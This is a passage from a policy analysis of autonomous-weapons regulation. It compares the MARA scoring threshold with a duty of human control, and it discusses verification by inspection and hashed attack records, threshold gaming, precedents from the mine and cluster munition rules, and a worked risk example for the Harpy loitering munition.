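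This flexibility is also the duty's main weakness, because a government could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control, change none of its weapons and declare that it had complied. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose what form it takes. According to the UN transcript of the final day, Turkey told the experts that the words "control and human judgment" add nothing to existing law and don't require constant direct control.

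### What inspectors could check

Tanks are large and easy to count, but two drones may look identical even though only one waits for an operator's command. An engineer can also change one into the other between inspections. This problem is serious for a MARA-style threshold because the three indicators that count double all depend heavily on software.

Inspectors are unlikely to get the code. Turkey put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. Even with full access, inspectors could prove only what the software did on the day of the visit.

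Inspectors could instead arrange a mixture of targets and decoys, ask the army to fly a drone over them, and watch whether it attacked without a command. This demonstration could catch a weapon that does more than its owner admits, but not one that its owner had temporarily restricted.

Records of real attacks are harder to fake if the army has to commit to them early. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a scheme in 2013. In a simple version, the control station stores the video, the operator's commands and the exact times. A computer then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The army gives the hash to an international body and keeps the file secret. If someone later alleges an unlawful attack, the army hands over the file, and investigators calculate the hash again. A match proves that nobody has edited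 the record since the army deposited the hash, but not that the record was genuine to begin with or that the operator was paying attention.

The records would suit a duty of human control better than a threshold, because they concern what people did in one attack. But neither rule can rely on surprise inspections the way limits on tanks or missiles can. The duty has the practical advantage that a court can apply it after an attack, question the commander and hold someone responsible without first establishing the weapon's score.

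### Designing to the line

Any threshold gives manufacturers a reason to keep their weapons just below it. MARA's imaginary robot insect has 90 points, five above the threshold. Its designer could bring it down to 84, below the threshold, by reducing target discrimination by three steps, because that indicator counts double. Humans would still have almost no control over the insect, and it would be worse at telling its intended victim from anyone else in the bunker.

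Selective reporting can also keep a weapon's score low. A swarm scores higher than a single boat, so a navy could declare each boat separately and never mention that they coordinate. A navy could also try to evade a duty of human control, for example by giving operators a veto they have no time to use, but a reviewer can test the veto in practice and reject it.

Weapons that fall below a line can also look approved. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but excludes a munition that has fewer than ten of them if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shells each release two submunitions that search for vehicles, and both remain outside the ban. Negotiators excluded such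 weapons on humanitarian grounds, because they leave far fewer unexploded bombs behind. But meeting these criteria does not show that a submunition that picks its own vehicle is under enough human control.

A treaty could reduce this danger by stating that a low score permits nothing and that every existing duty still applies. Panama made a similar point about the September text, insisting that nobody could interpret it in a way that conflicted with existing law. Such a clause would protect the law in court, but it would do less to stop an arms company from advertising a drone as "below the international threshold".

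### The case for numbers

Rules written in words also have problems. Delegates spent part of the last week in September on the order of "judgment" and "control". The chair also replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them ambiguous, but an engineer can't tell from either word how big a change has to be. Numbers at least make a disagreement visible. If one state wants to let a munition search for 20 minutes and another wants 60, they can compromise on 40, and everyone knows what they agreed.

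The convention already contains numerical limits. Its amended protocol on mines requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a back-up mechanism that deactivates them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The rule is transparent because any engineer can see what it requires, and comparable because it sets the same limits for every country. Armies could test a sample of mines against it without agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

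The rules on mines and cluster munitions are a strong precedent for numerical limits on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross observed that the draft set no maximum area or time, so those are obvious limits to add. The rules are a weak precedent for an index, because a weapon can't make up for failing one requirement by doing well on another. A mine must meet both figures, and a cluster munition must meet every condition to qualify for the exclusion. If negotiators want numbers, a short list of limits that each weapon must meet would avoid most of the problems with a total score.

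MARA could still help delegations prepare for negotiations. Without calculating a total score, two delegations could use its table of fourteen indicators to discover that they agree about a weapon's range but disagree about who selects its targets.

### Harpy under each rule

Harpy scores five points below MARA's threshold, so an official who relied on the score would not examine it further. But a rule on autonomous weapons that ignored Harpy would miss one of the clearest examples in service. Sauer himself calls it probably the best example of an existing weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision.

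| Rule | Result for Harpy | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| MARA threshold | No closer look | Five more points, from any indicators |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review before development and fielding | An operator who selects each radar |
| Red Cross proposal | Permitted only against military radars, with limits on its use | Evidence that its behaviour is unpredictable |
| Duty of human control | Depends on the attack | Time, area and knowledge of nearby radars |

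The duty requires scrutiny of Harpy, but doesn't immediately settle whether its use is acceptable. If an army launches Harpy towards an isolated air-defence site in a desert, after checking that no civilian radars are within reach, the crew knows what kind of object it will strike and has good reason to expect a military one. This attack could pass the Red Cross's test of controlling effects. Sauer might be stricter, since he suggests that all targets other than incoming munitions may require more human involvement than missile defence does.

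The same munition would be much harder to justify near a busy coast. Suppose civilian radars that Harpy could mistake for military ones start transmitting in the search area at an average rate of one every eight hours. Over a full flight of 160 minutes, the chance that at least one appears is 28 per cent. If a timer ended the search after 20 minutes, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. If the army also cut the search area to a quarter of its size, and the radars were evenly spread, the chance would be about 1 per cent. MARA would give Harpy almost the same score in all three cases.

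A commander can't tell from the figures how much risk is lawful, and would have to weigh them against the importance of the target. But if they show that even the shortest useful search is too dangerous, the duty of human control would require a different weapon. One such weapon, Israel Aerospace Industries' later Harop munition, sends video to an operator, who can choose the target and call off the attack as long as the radio link holds.
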